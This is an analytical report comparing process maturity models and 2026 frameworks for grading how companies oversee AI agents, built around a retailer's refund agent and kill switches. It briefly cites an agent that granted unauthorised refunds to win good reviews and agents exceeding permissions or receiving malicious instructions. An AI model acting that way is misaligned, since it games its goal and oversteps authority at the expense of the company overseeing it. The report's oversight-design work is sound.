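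The second set applies to the whole enterprise and covers leadership, culture, expertise in redesigning processes, and governance. Each enabler has four levels, P-1 to P-4, and each enterprise capability has four, E-1 to E-4. Anything too weak for the first level gets P-0 or E-0. Hammer graded both because he believed good processes need a supportive company around them.

This separation suits the retailer better than a single level for the whole company. The board could learn that the refund process has a clear owner and good metrics, while the company has little experience of managing change. The board could also compare the refund process with another that runs agents, such as purchasing.

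Respondents, usually from the company, grade each item by judging how true a set of statements is. A statement more than 80% correct is "largely true" and coloured green, one between 20% and 80% correct is yellow, and anything lower is red. These bands are wide for safety controls. Suppose the statement is "the owner can halt the agents in this process", and the retailer reads the percentage as a share of its agents. If it can halt 17 of 20, the statement is 85% correct and is coloured green, although three agents cannot be halted.

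Hammer used "governance" for the mechanisms that manage complex projects and change initiatives, which include a "process model", a map of all the company's processes. At E-1 the company has identified some of its processes, and at E-2 it has a complete map that senior executives accept. At E-3 it uses the map to set priorities for projects, and at E-4 it connects the map with those of its customers and suppliers. A company could do all of this and still not know whether an agent exceeds its permissions. The owner and the metrics are the parts of the model that matter most for overseeing agents, and Hammer put them among the process enablers, not under governance.

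De Bruin objected that such statements describe a company that already has a capability and do not explain how to develop it. For instance, a company at E-1 still has to decide how detailed its map should be and how to connect it with its risk management. She also considered the model a tool for redesigning processes, in which the enterprise matters mainly as support for a project. This is a fair reading of Hammer's wording, though a company redesigning a process around an agent may want such a tool.

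### Many models and few ways to measure

The success of CMMI led to as many as 200 maturity models, according to *Business Process Modeling*, an OMG brochure for its standards. OMG dismisses most of them because they describe how an organisation might look at different stages but give little guidance on how to get from one to the next. OMG was promoting its own model, and its figure covers many subjects besides business processes, but independent researchers had similar complaints. Rosemann and de Bruin found that the business process maturity models of 2005 lacked empirical tests, practical applications and sufficient depth in how they assessed each level.

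Maturity is harder to measure than to describe. De Bruin recounts that Maull and colleagues, in a 2003 study of companies redesigning their processes, tried to measure it by elapsed time, team size and budget. Some companies with large teams and budgets had barely begun, while others had finished with small teams and budgets. The researchers instead asked the companies how mature they thought they were, and used the objective measures only as a guide.

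De Bruin did not fully solve the problem either. She wrote that her capability areas "are not, in themselves, measures", and she left the development of measurement questions outside her thesis. When five other organisations described what they did in each area, their practices varied so widely that she recommended a "formative" measure of maturity. In a formative measure, the items together make up the thing measured, so leaving one out changes what the score means. In a reflective measure, the items are symptoms of a common cause, as a high temperature and shivering are symptoms of a fever, so one can stand in for another. The controls on an agent are formative, so an assessor has to test each one. Good logs, for example, are not evidence that the off switch works.

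A retailer using this literature will therefore find many sets of maturity levels but few tested questionnaires or rules for what counts as evidence. The OMG model is the most complete of the three designs because it specifies practices and kinds of evidence as well as levels.

### Which governance items suit agents

All three models are based on the assumption that people do most of the work, but much of what they include under governance, ownership and control does not depend on that assumption.

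| Item | What carries over to agents | What presupposes human performers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rights | Rules on who may decide what, within one process and across several | Reliance on staff to know when an unwritten limit applies |
| Process owner | A named executive who answers for the results | Nothing, since the owner is still a person |
| Standards and compliance | Limits, regular checks and reports of breaches | Training or a signed policy as a sign of compliance |
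| Metrics | Measures of cost, speed and error | Links between the measures and people's pay |
| Roles | Duties for those who build, supervise and audit agents | Career paths for those who do the work |
| Performers | The requirement that whoever does the work is competent | Interviews and qualifications as proof of competence |

Of the things these models grade, the process owner applies most easily to AI agents. Hammer's model grades the owner's identity, activities and authority separately, so it would reveal a common weakness, which is a named owner who lacks authority. For example, the retailer might name its head of customer service as owner of the refund process but let only the IT department switch off the agent.

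Pay is the clearest example of an item that does not apply to AI agents. De Bruin's governance factor includes linking the pay of individuals and teams to the performance of their process. An agent has no salary, but a badly chosen goal can distort its work as a badly chosen bonus distorts a person's, as with the customer-service agent that granted unauthorised refunds to get good reviews. An assessor could replace the item on pay with a question about who sets an agent's goals and who checks what it does to reach them.

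Some practices need an addition because agents change the risk. Under one practice in the OMG model, each work unit obtains the information and resources its people need, so that staff have the means to do their jobs. An agent should have only the access its task needs, so the practice would also have to limit access.

Assessing competence changes more when the performer is an agent. Interviewing a clerk about the refund policy gives an assessor some idea of how the clerk will apply it, and a training record adds a little more. An agent can recite the policy and still misapply it in one case in a thousand, so the evidence would have to come from tests and records of its work. None of the three models was designed to collect such evidence about the performer, although the OMG model could include it in its quantitative data.

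### What process researchers propose for agents

BPM researchers have begun to rethink their subject for AI agents. The fullest statement so far is *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto by 18 researchers from universities and from companies including IBM, SAP and Meta. It grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The manifesto starts from agents, human or artificial, that choose their own steps within limits, whereas older process software treats a process as a sequence of steps for a machine or a person to execute.

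They call this "framed autonomy". A frame is a set of rules and restrictions within which an agent may decide freely, and it can apply to a type of agent, a process or a whole organisation. They distinguish normative frames, which define what an agent must or must not do, from operational frames, which define how to do it. In their example, an agent handles students' assignments. An operational frame might require it to look up the student's name, record the details of a late assignment and send an email, in that order. A normative frame might only forbid it to delete a rejected assignment without informing the student, and leave the rest to the agent.

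It also matters whether a company puts a frame on each agent, on the whole process, or on both. Suppose two of the retailer's agents each receive a complaint about the same $180 order, one by email and one by chat, and both refund it. Each has stayed under its $200 limit, but the customer has received $360. Only a frame on the process, such as a limit of one refund per order, would prevent this. Calvanese and colleagues mention similar controls from purchasing, including overall spending limits that a company divides among its agents and a central payment system that enforces approval by two people.

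Assessors could grade framed autonomy by asking which frames exist, whether software enforces them, and whether anyone has tested them. The older models grade whether people follow a documented process, which is a poor test of an agent that is supposed to work out its own steps. But Calvanese and colleagues present much of framed autonomy as unfinished research. The open problems they list include how to write frames down, how to make them work on the data of large organisations, and even how to define an agent in terms that practitioners will understand.

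The manifesto lists three more capabilities: explainability, "conversational actionability" (discussing a process and acting on the discussion) and self-modification. Self-modification would complicate an appraisal. Calvanese and colleagues distinguish adaptation, in which an agent departs from the usual process for one unusual case, from evolution, in which the process itself changes for future cases. If agents can change the process in this second way, the process that an appraiser graded in March may no longer exist in June.

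Calvanese and colleagues deliberately order the four capabilities, putting framing first, because it keeps agents within limits, and self-modification last. This order is not a maturity scale, though it looks a little like one. The capabilities belong to agents and the systems they form, not to the organisation that governs them, and they have no levels, criteria or scoring rule.

In *Agentic Business Process Management*, Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues (2025) asked 22 BPM and automation practitioners from several industries what they would want. Most interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Ten of the practitioners were familiar with the term "agentic AI", and none had practical experience with it. Their answers are therefore expectations, often drawn from older automation that followed fixed rules. Two of the researchers also contributed to the manifesto, so the agreement between the two works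 is not independent confirmation.

Much of what the practitioners asked for is already in the older models, including defined roles and responsibilities, audit logs and compliance with company policy. One reasoned that an agent would replace a full-time employee and so needed "the same framework that the employee would be confronted with". This is a natural starting point, but it leaves out what employees themselves bring to a framework, such as a fear of being dismissed. Vu and colleagues' six recommendations include legal and ethical guardrails and fallback options in case an agent fails.

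Their study has no maturity scale for organisations either. The closest it comes is a scale for agents, the practitioners' idea of configurable autonomy. An agent begins with simple, low-risk tasks and receives more freedom as people come to trust it. The retailer could move its refund agent up this scale after six months without a visible mistake, even if nobody had checked enough refunds to find the mistakes or improved the means of stopping the agent.

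## Current proposals for grading the oversight of AI agents

A system that gives an agent more freedom as people come to trust it grades the agent, but the retailer's board wants a grade for the company. By 2026 several organisations offered models for grading companies. In some models a company scores higher for controlling its agents better, in others it scores higher for using agents more widely, and a few measure both on the same scale.

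### CMMI's extension to AI

CMMI AI Maturity (AIM) adds guidance on AI to the existing CMMI model and lets an organisation receive a separate result for AI. The CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM* (2026), an executive summary published in April, reports that all 31 practice areas now contain material on AI and that nearly half of the practices have AI-specific additions. More than 25 experts developed the material, and about 100 companies reviewed it. The formal launch followed in June.

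AIM keeps CMMI's practice areas, so existing appraisers can learn it quickly. But tasks specific to agents, such as stopping one mid-job, have to fit into areas designed for other work.

AIM has eight domains: development, services, data, people, safety, security, suppliers and virtual work. The development domain covers designing and building AI systems, and the services domain covers using them to serve customers. The safety domain covers reducing the likelihood and severity of harm from AI, and the people domain covers preparing staff to work with it. If the retailer's board received a single AIM level across all eight domains, that level would reflect staff training and suppliers as well as control of the refund agent.

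AIM also distinguishes three ways of using AI. In "human-augmented AI", people use AI to help them make decisions. In "autonomous augmentation", the AI carries out activities under human oversight. In "fully autonomous AI", the AI carries out activities independently. The retailer's refund agent is closest to fully autonomous. These scenarios help an organisation identify which guidance applies to it. They are not levels, so the retailer would not raise its AIM score by removing the human from larger refunds too.

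An AIM appraisal uses CMMI's methods, adapted for AI, so the appraisal team presumably still relies mainly on artifacts and affirmations. Certified lead appraisers can take an extra course on planning and scoping AI appraisals and analysing performance. The result does not change any CMMI level the organisation already holds. The CMMI Institute also publishes "crosswalks" that match its practices to international standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. A company can therefore use much of the same evidence for both the appraisal and ISO/IEC 42001, which saves money but does not make the evidence stronger.

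Three organisations went through pilot appraisals: IBM Consulting, Infosys and Government Technical Services Corporation (GTSC). IBM Consulting was the founding sponsor of the working group that wrote the AI material. In ISACA's announcement of the pilot, an Infosys executive says that his company contributed to "the content and assessment method". At least two of the three therefore helped to shape the criteria they were graded on. Testing a draft on the people who know it best is normal and can produce detailed comments, but these organisations are also more likely than an ordinary retailer to understand the criteria and to have the documents they require.

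The CMMI Institute wanted the pilot to confirm that appraisers could apply AIM "reliably and consistently across diverse industries and domains". Three organisations are too few to confirm that, particularly when two are large sellers of IT services. A better test of reliability would have two teams appraise the same organisation separately and compare their results. Neither the pilot announcement nor ISACA's later launch announcement describes such a comparison or gives the levels that the three organisations reached. GTSC's chief executive said the pilot had given his company "the honest baseline we needed", which suggests that the appraisers found something to improve.

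### Models written for agents

Acharya (2026), in *Governing the Agentic Enterprise*, proposes a model specifically for agents, the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model, which has five levels and 12 governance domains. He bases it on ISO/IEC 42001 and on the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST. The model's most useful addition is a list of five patterns of agent sprawl, each of which Acharya links to a way of estimating its cost. At the retailer they might look like this:

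- **Functional duplication:** the email team and the chat team each build a refund agent.
- **Shadow agents:** a store manager connects an agent to the order system without telling anyone.
- **Orphaned agents:** an agent keeps running after its owner leaves the company.
- **Permission creep:** an agent that once needed access to payment records for a special project never loses it.
- **Unmonitored delegation chains:** the refund agent passes a case to a second agent, which passes it to a third, and nobody can trace who authorised the payment.

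An assessor can look for these faults directly, which is not possible with a policy. Comparing the company's register of agents with the accounts active on its systems would reveal shadow agents, and comparing it with the staff list would reveal orphaned ones. If the retailer claimed Level 4 but had six ownerless agents with access to payments, the board would have good reason to doubt the level. Acharya's evidence that higher levels reduce sprawl comes from a simulation.

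*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) proposes a six-level scale on which organisations grade themselves on how carefully they have established who or what may make each decision. At the level called "Agent-Design Audited", the organisation examines who controls an agent's objectives, its permissions and the data it uses to work out its own authority. This would alert the board that whoever can raise the $200 ceiling on refunds has more influence over the company's losses than anyone who approves a single payment. A review of individual refunds would miss this. The paper offers the scale as an organising tool and does not present it as empirically validated.

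### Better oversight or wider adoption

All the models described so far are mainly oversight ladders, on which a higher level is supposed to indicate better control. An organisation moves up an adoption ladder by using agents more widely or giving them more autonomy. The two are easy to confuse because both use words such as "managed" and "optimised", and because a company that relies heavily on agents ought to control them well.

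One way to tell an oversight ladder from an adoption ladder is to check how a company's level would change if it withdrew an agent it could not control. If the retailer found that it had no reliable way to detect wrong refunds and suspended its agent until it had one, its level should stay the same or rise on an oversight ladder, but would fall on an adoption ladder. *AgentStripes* (2026), which sorts existing models by what they assess, puts both kinds in one class, for organisations "prepared to adopt or govern agents".

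*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives the clearest example of a ladder based on autonomy. Its five "Allowed Autonomy Levels", A1 to A5, describe what an organisation authorises an agent to do, which may be much less than the agent can do. At the bottom, the agent only supports human decisions. At A3 the organisation supervises the agent while it works, at A4 it sets rules in advance, and at A5 it delegates authority to the agent. The paper predicts that most applications will stay between A1 and A3, because A4 and A5 need much stronger justification and safeguards.

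This is a sensible way to classify agents, provided nobody treats a high level as an endorsement. An agent at A5 should have strong safeguards, but the label means only that the company has authorised that much autonomy. According to the paper, context also matters as much as the agent's abilities. A coding agent's changes to a repository can usually be undone, while the effects of commands sent to a chemical plant may be irreversible. Two agents built on the same AI model could therefore deserve different levels.

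### Microsoft's model for adopting agents

Microsoft's *Agentic AI adoption maturity model* explicitly builds on the CMM. Its levels are 100 (Initial), 200 (Repeatable), 300 (Defined), 400 (Capable) and 500 (Efficient), with the first three names taken from the CMM. An organisation grades itself on five pillars: AI strategy and experience, business strategy, governance and security, technology and data, and organisation and culture.

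Unlike the staged CMM, Microsoft's *How to use the agentic AI adoption maturity model* advises companies not to combine the pillars into an overall score, because doing so could hide critical gaps, and suggests plotting them on a radar chart. It also tells companies to judge what is consistently true and not to rely on isolated examples. This is good advice, but in a self-assessment nobody else checks whether a company has followed it.

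The governance pillar is an oversight ladder. Microsoft's *Pillar 3* describes roughly the following progress in human oversight:

| Level | Human oversight of agents |
|---|---|
| 100 | Agents run without formal oversight, and it is unclear who may make decisions about them. |
| 200 | Some approval steps exist, such as a security review before launch, but they depend on the diligence of individuals. |
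| 300 | The company classifies agents by purpose, criticality and autonomy, and sets approval rules for each class. A central team or council begins to oversee the riskier uses. |
| 400 | The council actively reviews and monitors agents' behaviour, while teams approve low-risk agents themselves. |
| 500 | The company varies controls and autonomy by type of agent, and keeps adapting them to usage, risk and regulation. |

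Most of this concerns how agents are approved, but the retailer also needs to know how refunds are approved. It could reach Level 400 with a diligent council and still employ reviewers who approve every payment without checking it. None of the five level descriptions in this pillar explicitly requires a way to halt an agent. The closest is Level 400, where monitoring systems can trigger "automated remediation". In the culture pillar, Microsoft gives an operations lead the job of deciding when to pause or retire agents, but the lead still needs a working mechanism for stopping them.

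Microsoft lists "governance theater" as a typical failing at Level 200, meaning that a company creates processes that add work without making its agents meaningfully safer or more reliable. It recommends measuring whether governance reduces actual risk. A company can still have this failing at Level 300, because much of that level consists of documented standards, formal classifications and assigned responsibilities, all of which a company can have without reducing its risks.

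The culture pillar, by contrast, grades how widely a company has adopted agents. In Microsoft's *Pillar 5*, a company at Level 500 "operates as an agent-first enterprise", and its leaders visibly use AI in their daily work. A retailer that kept people in charge of most customer service because its customers preferred them would struggle to reach that level, however well it controlled its few agents. Microsoft sells software for building and using agents, and its advice to companies at Level 100 includes exploring its own assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The pillar may help a company that has already decided to adopt agents widely, but a board can't use it to judge whether that decision is wise.

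*The CASE Framework* (2026) describes both Microsoft's model and Acharya's as measuring whether governance activities exist and how widely organisations have adopted them. This description fits Microsoft's governance pillar, but its culture pillar also measures how widely an organisation has adopted the agents themselves.

Microsoft's 2025 research on agent readiness provides some context for the model but does little to validate it. The research divides organisations into four groups by their readiness in strategy and execution, and reports that the "Achievers" lead on all five of its readiness pillars. This is nearly true by definition, since Achievers are the organisations with high readiness. The answers were also self-reported, as Microsoft notes, so they cannot show whether the organisations controlled their agents well.

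### OWASP's two axes

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes free security guidance, avoids much of this confusion by grading deployment and governance separately. Its Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model appears in OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. Ariel Fogel, a co-lead of the report and a researcher at the company Pillar Security, introduced the model at a conference on 4 June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) lists these tiers of deployment:

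- **AT0, shadow AI:** staff use AI tools without the organisation's knowledge or approval.
- **AT1, vendor-embedded assistant:** the supplier builds and fully controls the assistant.
- **AT2, platform-integrated:** an AI platform works with the organisation's data but cannot run arbitrary code.
- **AT3, citizen-developer agent:** staff configure an agent with little or no code, and it acts on real company data.
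- **AT4, code-executing agent:** the agent writes and runs code, using the privileges it has on a computer or in the cloud.
- **AT5, custom in-house agent:** the organisation builds the agent and controls its identity, tools and limits.

The deployment axis also extends to multi-agent and federated systems. The other axis grades governance, starting at Level 0, where oversight is informal and logging is minimal. Level 1 has pilot projects without defined limits on autonomy or rules for when to involve a person. Level 2 adds formal policies, a named owner and mandatory human involvement in high-impact decisions, but monitoring is only periodic. At Level 3, the highest, live dashboards monitor for unusual behaviour, software enforces policies, and kill switches let people pause an agent's autonomy.

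An organisation rates each workflow that uses agents on both axes and looks up the result in a coloured grid. Green means governance matches the deployment, yellow means the people responsible may not see everything the agents do, and red means governance is inadequate. John Sotiropoulos, another OWASP leader, advises starting with the most advanced agents in use and the riskiest work. If the retailer built its refund agent in-house, the agent would be at AT5 and, with Level 1 governance, would presumably fall in a red cell.

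The retailer could then either improve its governance or restrict the agent until its existing controls are enough. It might lower the ceiling from $200 to $20, or let the agent recommend refunds but not pay them. Under most maturity models, an organisation can improve its result only by reaching a higher level. Under OWASP's grid, it can also do so by reducing the risk, which is often quicker and cheaper. The grid is applied to each workflow separately, so the retailer can restrict the agent that handles refunds without restricting the one that answers questions about opening hours.

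The tiers, however, use different criteria. AT0 depends on whether the organisation knows about a tool, AT4 on what the tool can do, and AT5 on who built the agent. An agent that an employee secretly uses to execute code would therefore fit both AT0 and AT4, and an in-house agent that can only read a product catalogue ranks above a bought one that can run code on company servers. Level 1 of the governance axis also partly describes adoption, since it refers to pilots with single agents or small workflows. The retailer could keep its agents at that scale and still govern them at Level 3.

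### A hospital model with two kinds of level

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) shows how easily the two kinds of ladder get mixed together. Its model, first released in January and revised in May, has four levels. At Level 1 (Ad-hoc), a hospital runs single-purpose agents in isolation, such as a chatbot that answers common questions. Level 2 (Managed) adds shared access controls and logs. At Level 3 (Integrated), agents work together using shared knowledge and policies. At Level 4 (Optimized), a central "orchestrator" sets their priorities, coordinates their work and resolves conflicts between them.

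Level 2 describes better oversight, but Levels 3 and 4 mostly describe agents that are more closely connected. Prakash and colleagues then give each level a set of numerical thresholds, and these are almost entirely about oversight:

| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a named owner | Under 50% | At least 80% | At least 95% | At least 99% |
| Median time to revoke an agent's credentials | Over 30 days | At most 14 days | At most 7 days | At most 48 hours |
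| Tool calls logged | Under 25% | At least 60% | At least 85% | At least 95% |
| Agents running without an active owner or approval | Over 20% | At most 10% | At most 5% | At most 2% |
| Workflows limited to the minimum patient data | Under 40% | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 95% |
| Agents operating outside their approved settings | Over 30% | At most 15% | At most 8% | At most 3% |
| Incidents per agent per month | Over 0.15 | At most 0.10 | At most 0.05 | At most 0.02 |

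The two definitions can place the same organisation at very different levels. A small hospital might have five separate chatbots that meet every threshold in the table's last column. The table would put it at Level 4, but the written description would put it at Level 1 because its agents work in isolation. A large hospital might have an orchestrator directing 40 agents, only 18 of which have a named owner. It resembles the written description of Level 4, but its share of owned agents, 45%, falls in the table's Level 1 column. The small hospital could meet both definitions of Level 4 only by connecting its chatbots, which might add risk without benefiting patients.

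The thresholds are still more useful than most of the criteria in these models, because they specify exactly what to measure. They also form a non-compensatory score, since a hospital must meet all seven to reach a level. But the exact numbers have a weak basis. According to the paper, three of the seven rows rest on expert judgement, two on presumed regulatory expectations, one on a simulation parameter and one on an assumption.

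The incident threshold also produces unstable grades for small fleets. With five agents, one incident in a month gives a rate of 0.2, which would move the small hospital from Level 4 to Level 1 if it graded itself monthly. If the hospital failed to notice the incident, it would stay at Level 4. Requiring good logs reduces that risk, but only if somebody or something examines them.

Prakash and colleagues tested the model by simulation because no deployment data existed. They created three imaginary hospitals with 150, 400 and 800 beds, and simulated six months at each under four forms of governance: none, only a register of agents, generic risk management based on NIST's framework, and their own system, Unified Agent Lifecycle Management (UALM). They ran each combination 1,000 times. Random events included agents losing their owners, gaining excessive access to patient data and receiving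 malicious instructions. Only hospitals with UALM reached Level 2, and they did so in 18% to 21% of runs.

Prakash and colleagues consider this preliminary evidence that the levels can distinguish good governance from bad. But they had assumed that UALM would detect 78% to 92% of problems and the generic approach 25% to 50%. The simulation's results follow from those assumptions, so they are weak evidence of whether a real hospital at Level 2 would be safer than one at Level 1.

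It does show how demanding the scoring rule is. After six months with UALM, the medium-sized hospital's average results met six of the seven thresholds for Level 2, several of them easily. Its median time to revoke credentials, for instance, was 3.1 days against a limit of 14. It missed only the threshold for incident rate, with 0.12 incidents per agent per month against a limit of 0.10.

### The proposals compared

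AIM has the clearest arrangement for outside appraisal, and the hospital model has the most specific numerical evidence. The retailer's board would want someone independent to check measured results, but neither proposal offers this.

| Proposal | What it grades | Levels | Who assesses, and on what evidence | Published support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMI AIM | An organisation's processes for building, buying and using AI | CMMI's maturity and capability levels | Certified appraisers, using CMMI's methods | Pilot with three organisations, including the sponsor |
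| Acharya | Governance of agents in 12 domains | Five | Ratings in each domain | Simulation |
| *The Authority Resolution Framework* | Control over who or what may decide | Six | The organisation, by comparing itself with the level descriptions | None, by the author's account |
| Microsoft | Adoption and governance of agents in five pillars | Five per pillar | The organisation, from what it can observe to be consistently true | Self-reported survey on agent readiness |
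| OWASP's model | Type of deployment and quality of governance, on separate axes | Six deployment tiers and four governance levels | The organisation, by placing each workflow on both axes | Expert guidance |
| Prakash and colleagues | Integration of agents in the descriptions, oversight in the thresholds | Four | The organisation, from seven measured indicators | Simulation |

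## Whether one fixed order of levels fits

OWASP's model puts kill switches at Level 3, the highest level of its governance axis. A company that added controls in the order of the levels would run its agents without a dependable way to stop them until it reached Level 3. OWASP's grid would mark a powerful agent run this way in red, but a model with only a single scale of levels would not flag the danger.

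Staged models rest on three premises:

- Each level supports the next, so practices from a higher level will not work properly until the lower ones are in place.
- The right order is the same for every organisation.
- An organisation is only as mature as its weakest required area.

A company could accept one of these and reject the others. For example, it might agree that nobody can revoke an agent's access without knowing the agent exists, but doubt that a bank and a bookshop should work through the same list in the same order.

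### The argument against skipping levels

In 1993, Paulk and colleagues defended the fixed order by arguing that, under pressure, processes without a proper foundation "fail at the very point they are needed most". For example, a contractor at Level 1 might introduce peer reviews, a Level 3 practice, before its managers have learned to plan realistically. The project falls behind because its schedule was never achievable, and the managers cancel the reviews to save time.

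They argued similarly about the upper levels. An organisation that measures its work (Level 4) before it has a standard process (Level 3) gets figures it cannot compare across projects. One team may count a defect when a tester finds it, and another only when a customer complains. An organisation that tries to improve continuously (Level 5) before controlling variation (Level 4) cannot tell whether a change helped, so decisions can "degenerate into religious wars".

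The argument that Level 4 must come before Level 5 is stronger than the one about peer reviews. It is almost a matter of logic, since nobody can detect a small improvement in very noisy results. The argument about peer reviews is a prediction about how managers behave, and a company whose managers refused to cancel the reviews would be an exception.

Paulk and colleagues objected to skipping a level, but they accepted that an organisation could use practices from higher levels early. They thought an organisation at Level 1 or 2 might benefit from peer reviews, from ranking the causes of its defects (Level 4) or from trying out new technology (Level 5). They noted that advisers often tell Level 1 organisations to set up a group responsible for the software process, although such a group belongs to Level 3.

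Under their rule, the retailer could build an off switch first but would get no credit for it before meeting every goal at the lower levels. A manager whose bonus depends on reaching Level 2 would have a reason to put off building the switch.

### Five companies with different priorities

If the right order of levels were the same for every organisation, those at a similar stage should be working on similar things. De Bruin examined this by comparing five organisations: four in Australia (a university, a railway, a federal science agency and a state government department) and an aviation company based in the United States. Each had begun a business process management programme between 2000 and 2005. Staff rated how much their programme had emphasised each of her 30 capability areas in its first and most recent years, using a seven-point scale.

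In the first year, no area ranked in the top quarter for all five. Priorities seem to have depended on each organisation's circumstances. The state department's executives gave its programme little support at first (1.9 out of 7), and the department concentrated on people and culture. By the end, their support had risen to 5.7. The science agency acquired new software for modelling processes and raised its emphasis on modelling tools by four points, while its emphasis on the other four areas of information technology barely changed.

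The companies did not always move forward, either. The science agency and the aviation company reduced their emphasis on some areas. The railway's programme lost its mandate from senior leaders after changes among the executives and the board, and winning leaders' attention fell from the top quarter of its priorities to the bottom quarter. De Bruin concluded that progress "does not universally follow the same stages". She describes long periods of gradual change alternating with bursts of activity, which a new law or computer system may set off.

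The study is a weaker test of staged models than this suggests. She collected the data only once, so the first-year ratings depend on people's memories of events several years earlier. She also measured emphasis, not maturity, and warned that emphasis does not equal success. Perhaps the companies chose different orders and some chose badly, in which case a staged model could have helped them.

Some of her data even supports a fixed order. Neither process measures nor process standards reached the top quarter for any company in either year. By the last year, all five companies ranked the link between process metrics and performance in the bottom quarter. When free to choose, the companies all neglected much the same work, which a staged model would have required.

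De Bruin also saw signs that some organisations shared a path. The three organisations whose programmes covered the whole enterprise resembled one another, as did the two with narrower programmes, which put more emphasis on methods and technology. If larger studies confirmed this, it would support using different orders of levels for different kinds of organisation.

### Older doubts about stage theories

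Researchers had already had this argument about computing. In 1973 Richard Nolan published a model in which an organisation's use of computers grows in stages. He offered it as a tentative hypothesis, but *Evolution and Organizational Information Systems* (King and Kraemer, 1983) says some proponents came to treat it as empirically validated. King and Kraemer wrote that the model could be tested only by waiting to see whether its predictions came true, and by then they had not. They also judged many of its assumptions "empirically weak and intuitively implausible". *A Critique of the Stage Hypothesis* (1984) summarised seven empirical studies from the previous six years, which together cast "considerable doubt" on the model as an explanation of how computing grows.

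Some findings were more favourable to Nolan. *Effect of Organizational Maturity on End-Users' Satisfaction with Information Systems* (Mahmood and Becker, 1985) found a significant relationship between users' satisfaction and Nolan's measures of maturity, although the individual measures were weak predictors. This is some evidence that the things Nolan measured matter, but it does not show that organisations must acquire them in his order. Similarly, any study which finds that organisations at higher maturity levels get better results may support the practices without showing that they must be adopted in a fixed order.

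### Whether an off switch can wait

An organisation may need several years to reach Level 2 and about two more to reach Level 3, according to estimates in the 1993 model. A retailer that waited until Level 3 to add a tested off switch could therefore run its agents for five years without one.

The argument about foundations still applies to the switch, but on a smaller scale. To stop its refund agent, the retailer has to know that the agent exists, which accounts it uses, who may stop it, and who will handle the refunds it leaves undone. Without these, the switch could fail under stress, much as Paulk and colleagues feared for peer reviews. But the retailer could arrange all four for one agent before its launch, without a company-wide training programme or a standard process for every department, so the switch doesn't depend on the maturity level of the whole company.

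The kill switch also needs early testing. *The CASE Framework*, written by people who have run large agent platforms, reports that overrides, rollbacks and automatic cut-offs stayed useful only when staff practised them in scheduled drills. Yet its maturity model requires drills rather late. It grades four layers: control of each agent, interactions between agents, human supervision, and day-to-day operations. Each layer gets a score from 0 to 1, mostly according to how many of eight to ten listed mechanisms the organisation has. A score of 0.50 requires half of them, while 0.75 requires all of them and at least yearly drills. An organisation could therefore score 0.50 on every layer, which earns Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, without having a kill switch.

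A firm of 20 people might have a single agent, which answers staff questions from the company handbook and cannot change anything. The firm should know who owns the agent, limit what it can read and check its answers from time to time. It would gain little from Level 4 of the CMM, which requires numerical targets and measured limits for processes, because the worst likely result of a wrong answer is a confused employee. If the folder containing the handbook also held medical records, the firm would also need to test that the agent could not reveal them.

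### Safeguards that depend on permission

The alternative to a fixed order is to decide which controls each agent needs before the company lets it do more. *Separating Capability from Permission*, from researchers at ExxonMobil, divides this decision into steps. Reviewers first rate what an agent is technically able to do, from C1 (it returns a result when called) to C5 (it could run a whole operation independently). The rating caps the autonomy the company may allow, so an agent rated C3 can receive at most autonomy level A3. Reviewers then judge whether the risk at that level is acceptable, given the possible harm, whether people could reverse it, and who would answer for it. If the risk is too high, they consider the next level down. If it is too high even at A1, the company has to redesign the system before deploying it.

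The researchers describe two of their company's systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out the whole job, so it is rated C4, but the company allows it only A3 because a bad repair could corrupt other systems that use the data. A supervisor approves consequential actions and can reverse them. The other system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It can act under supervision (C3), but the company permits it only to give advice (A2) because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

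ExxonMobil can raise or lower either permission without rating the agent's abilities again. The data agent could start by recommending repairs, begin making them when the company has better ways to undo mistakes, and go back to recommending them if conditions change. A maturity level is less suited to this kind of adjustment because a fall from Level 3 to Level 2 looks like a failure, even though withdrawing an agent's permission may be what a well-governed company should do.

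The scheme calls for stronger safeguards as autonomy increases, but it does not give a full list of them. At A3, each action needs a person's approval, a way to reverse it or some means of limiting the damage. For the retailer, a more detailed version might look like this:

| What the agent may do | Controls that must work first |
|---|---|
| Answer questions from public information | An entry in the register, a named owner, and access to that information only |
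| Recommend refunds for staff to pay | All of the above, and a test of how often staff catch a wrong recommendation |
| Pay refunds of up to $200 | All of the above, a ceiling in the payment software, monitoring of totals, a tested off switch, and staff who can take over |
| Pass cases to other agents that can pay | All of the above, a limit on refunds per order, and a test of the agents working together |

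Under this rule, a company must have an off switch in place before its agent makes a first payment, whatever the state of the company's training programme. The rule keeps the most convincing part of the argument against skipping levels, that some controls have to come before others. But it does not require the full list of controls for an agent that only reads.

This approach has its own weaknesses. The company that wants to use the agent also judges its risk, and the ExxonMobil researchers leave that judgement to the company's existing risk questionnaire. They have not yet studied how consistently different reviewers assign the levels. Reviewing one agent at a time can also miss problems between agents, such as two agents each refunding $180 for the same order, so the researchers rate the abilities of a group of cooperating agents as a single system. Some tasks still belong to the whole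 company, because reviewing registered agents will not uncover unregistered ones. The retailer would therefore still need a short list of company-wide requirements.

### Averages, minimums and weights

Suppose an assessor rates the retailer from 1 to 5 on the seven tasks of agent governance, giving six of them a 4 and stopping agents a 1. If the board hears only the average, about 3.6, it may think the company is nearly ready. If it hears only the minimum, 1, it may think that nothing works. Neither number shows that the company is good at six tasks but cannot stop its agents.

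Averaging the ratings also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Paulk and colleagues called their levels an ordinal scale, which means that the numbers show order but not distance. For an off switch, the step from 1 to 2 might be going from having none to having one, while the step from 4 to 5 might be testing it every month instead of every quarter.

*The CASE Framework* offers a compromise, which gives most of the weight to the weakest layer but some to the rest:

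Index = 0.6 × lowest layer score + 0.4 × average of the layer scores

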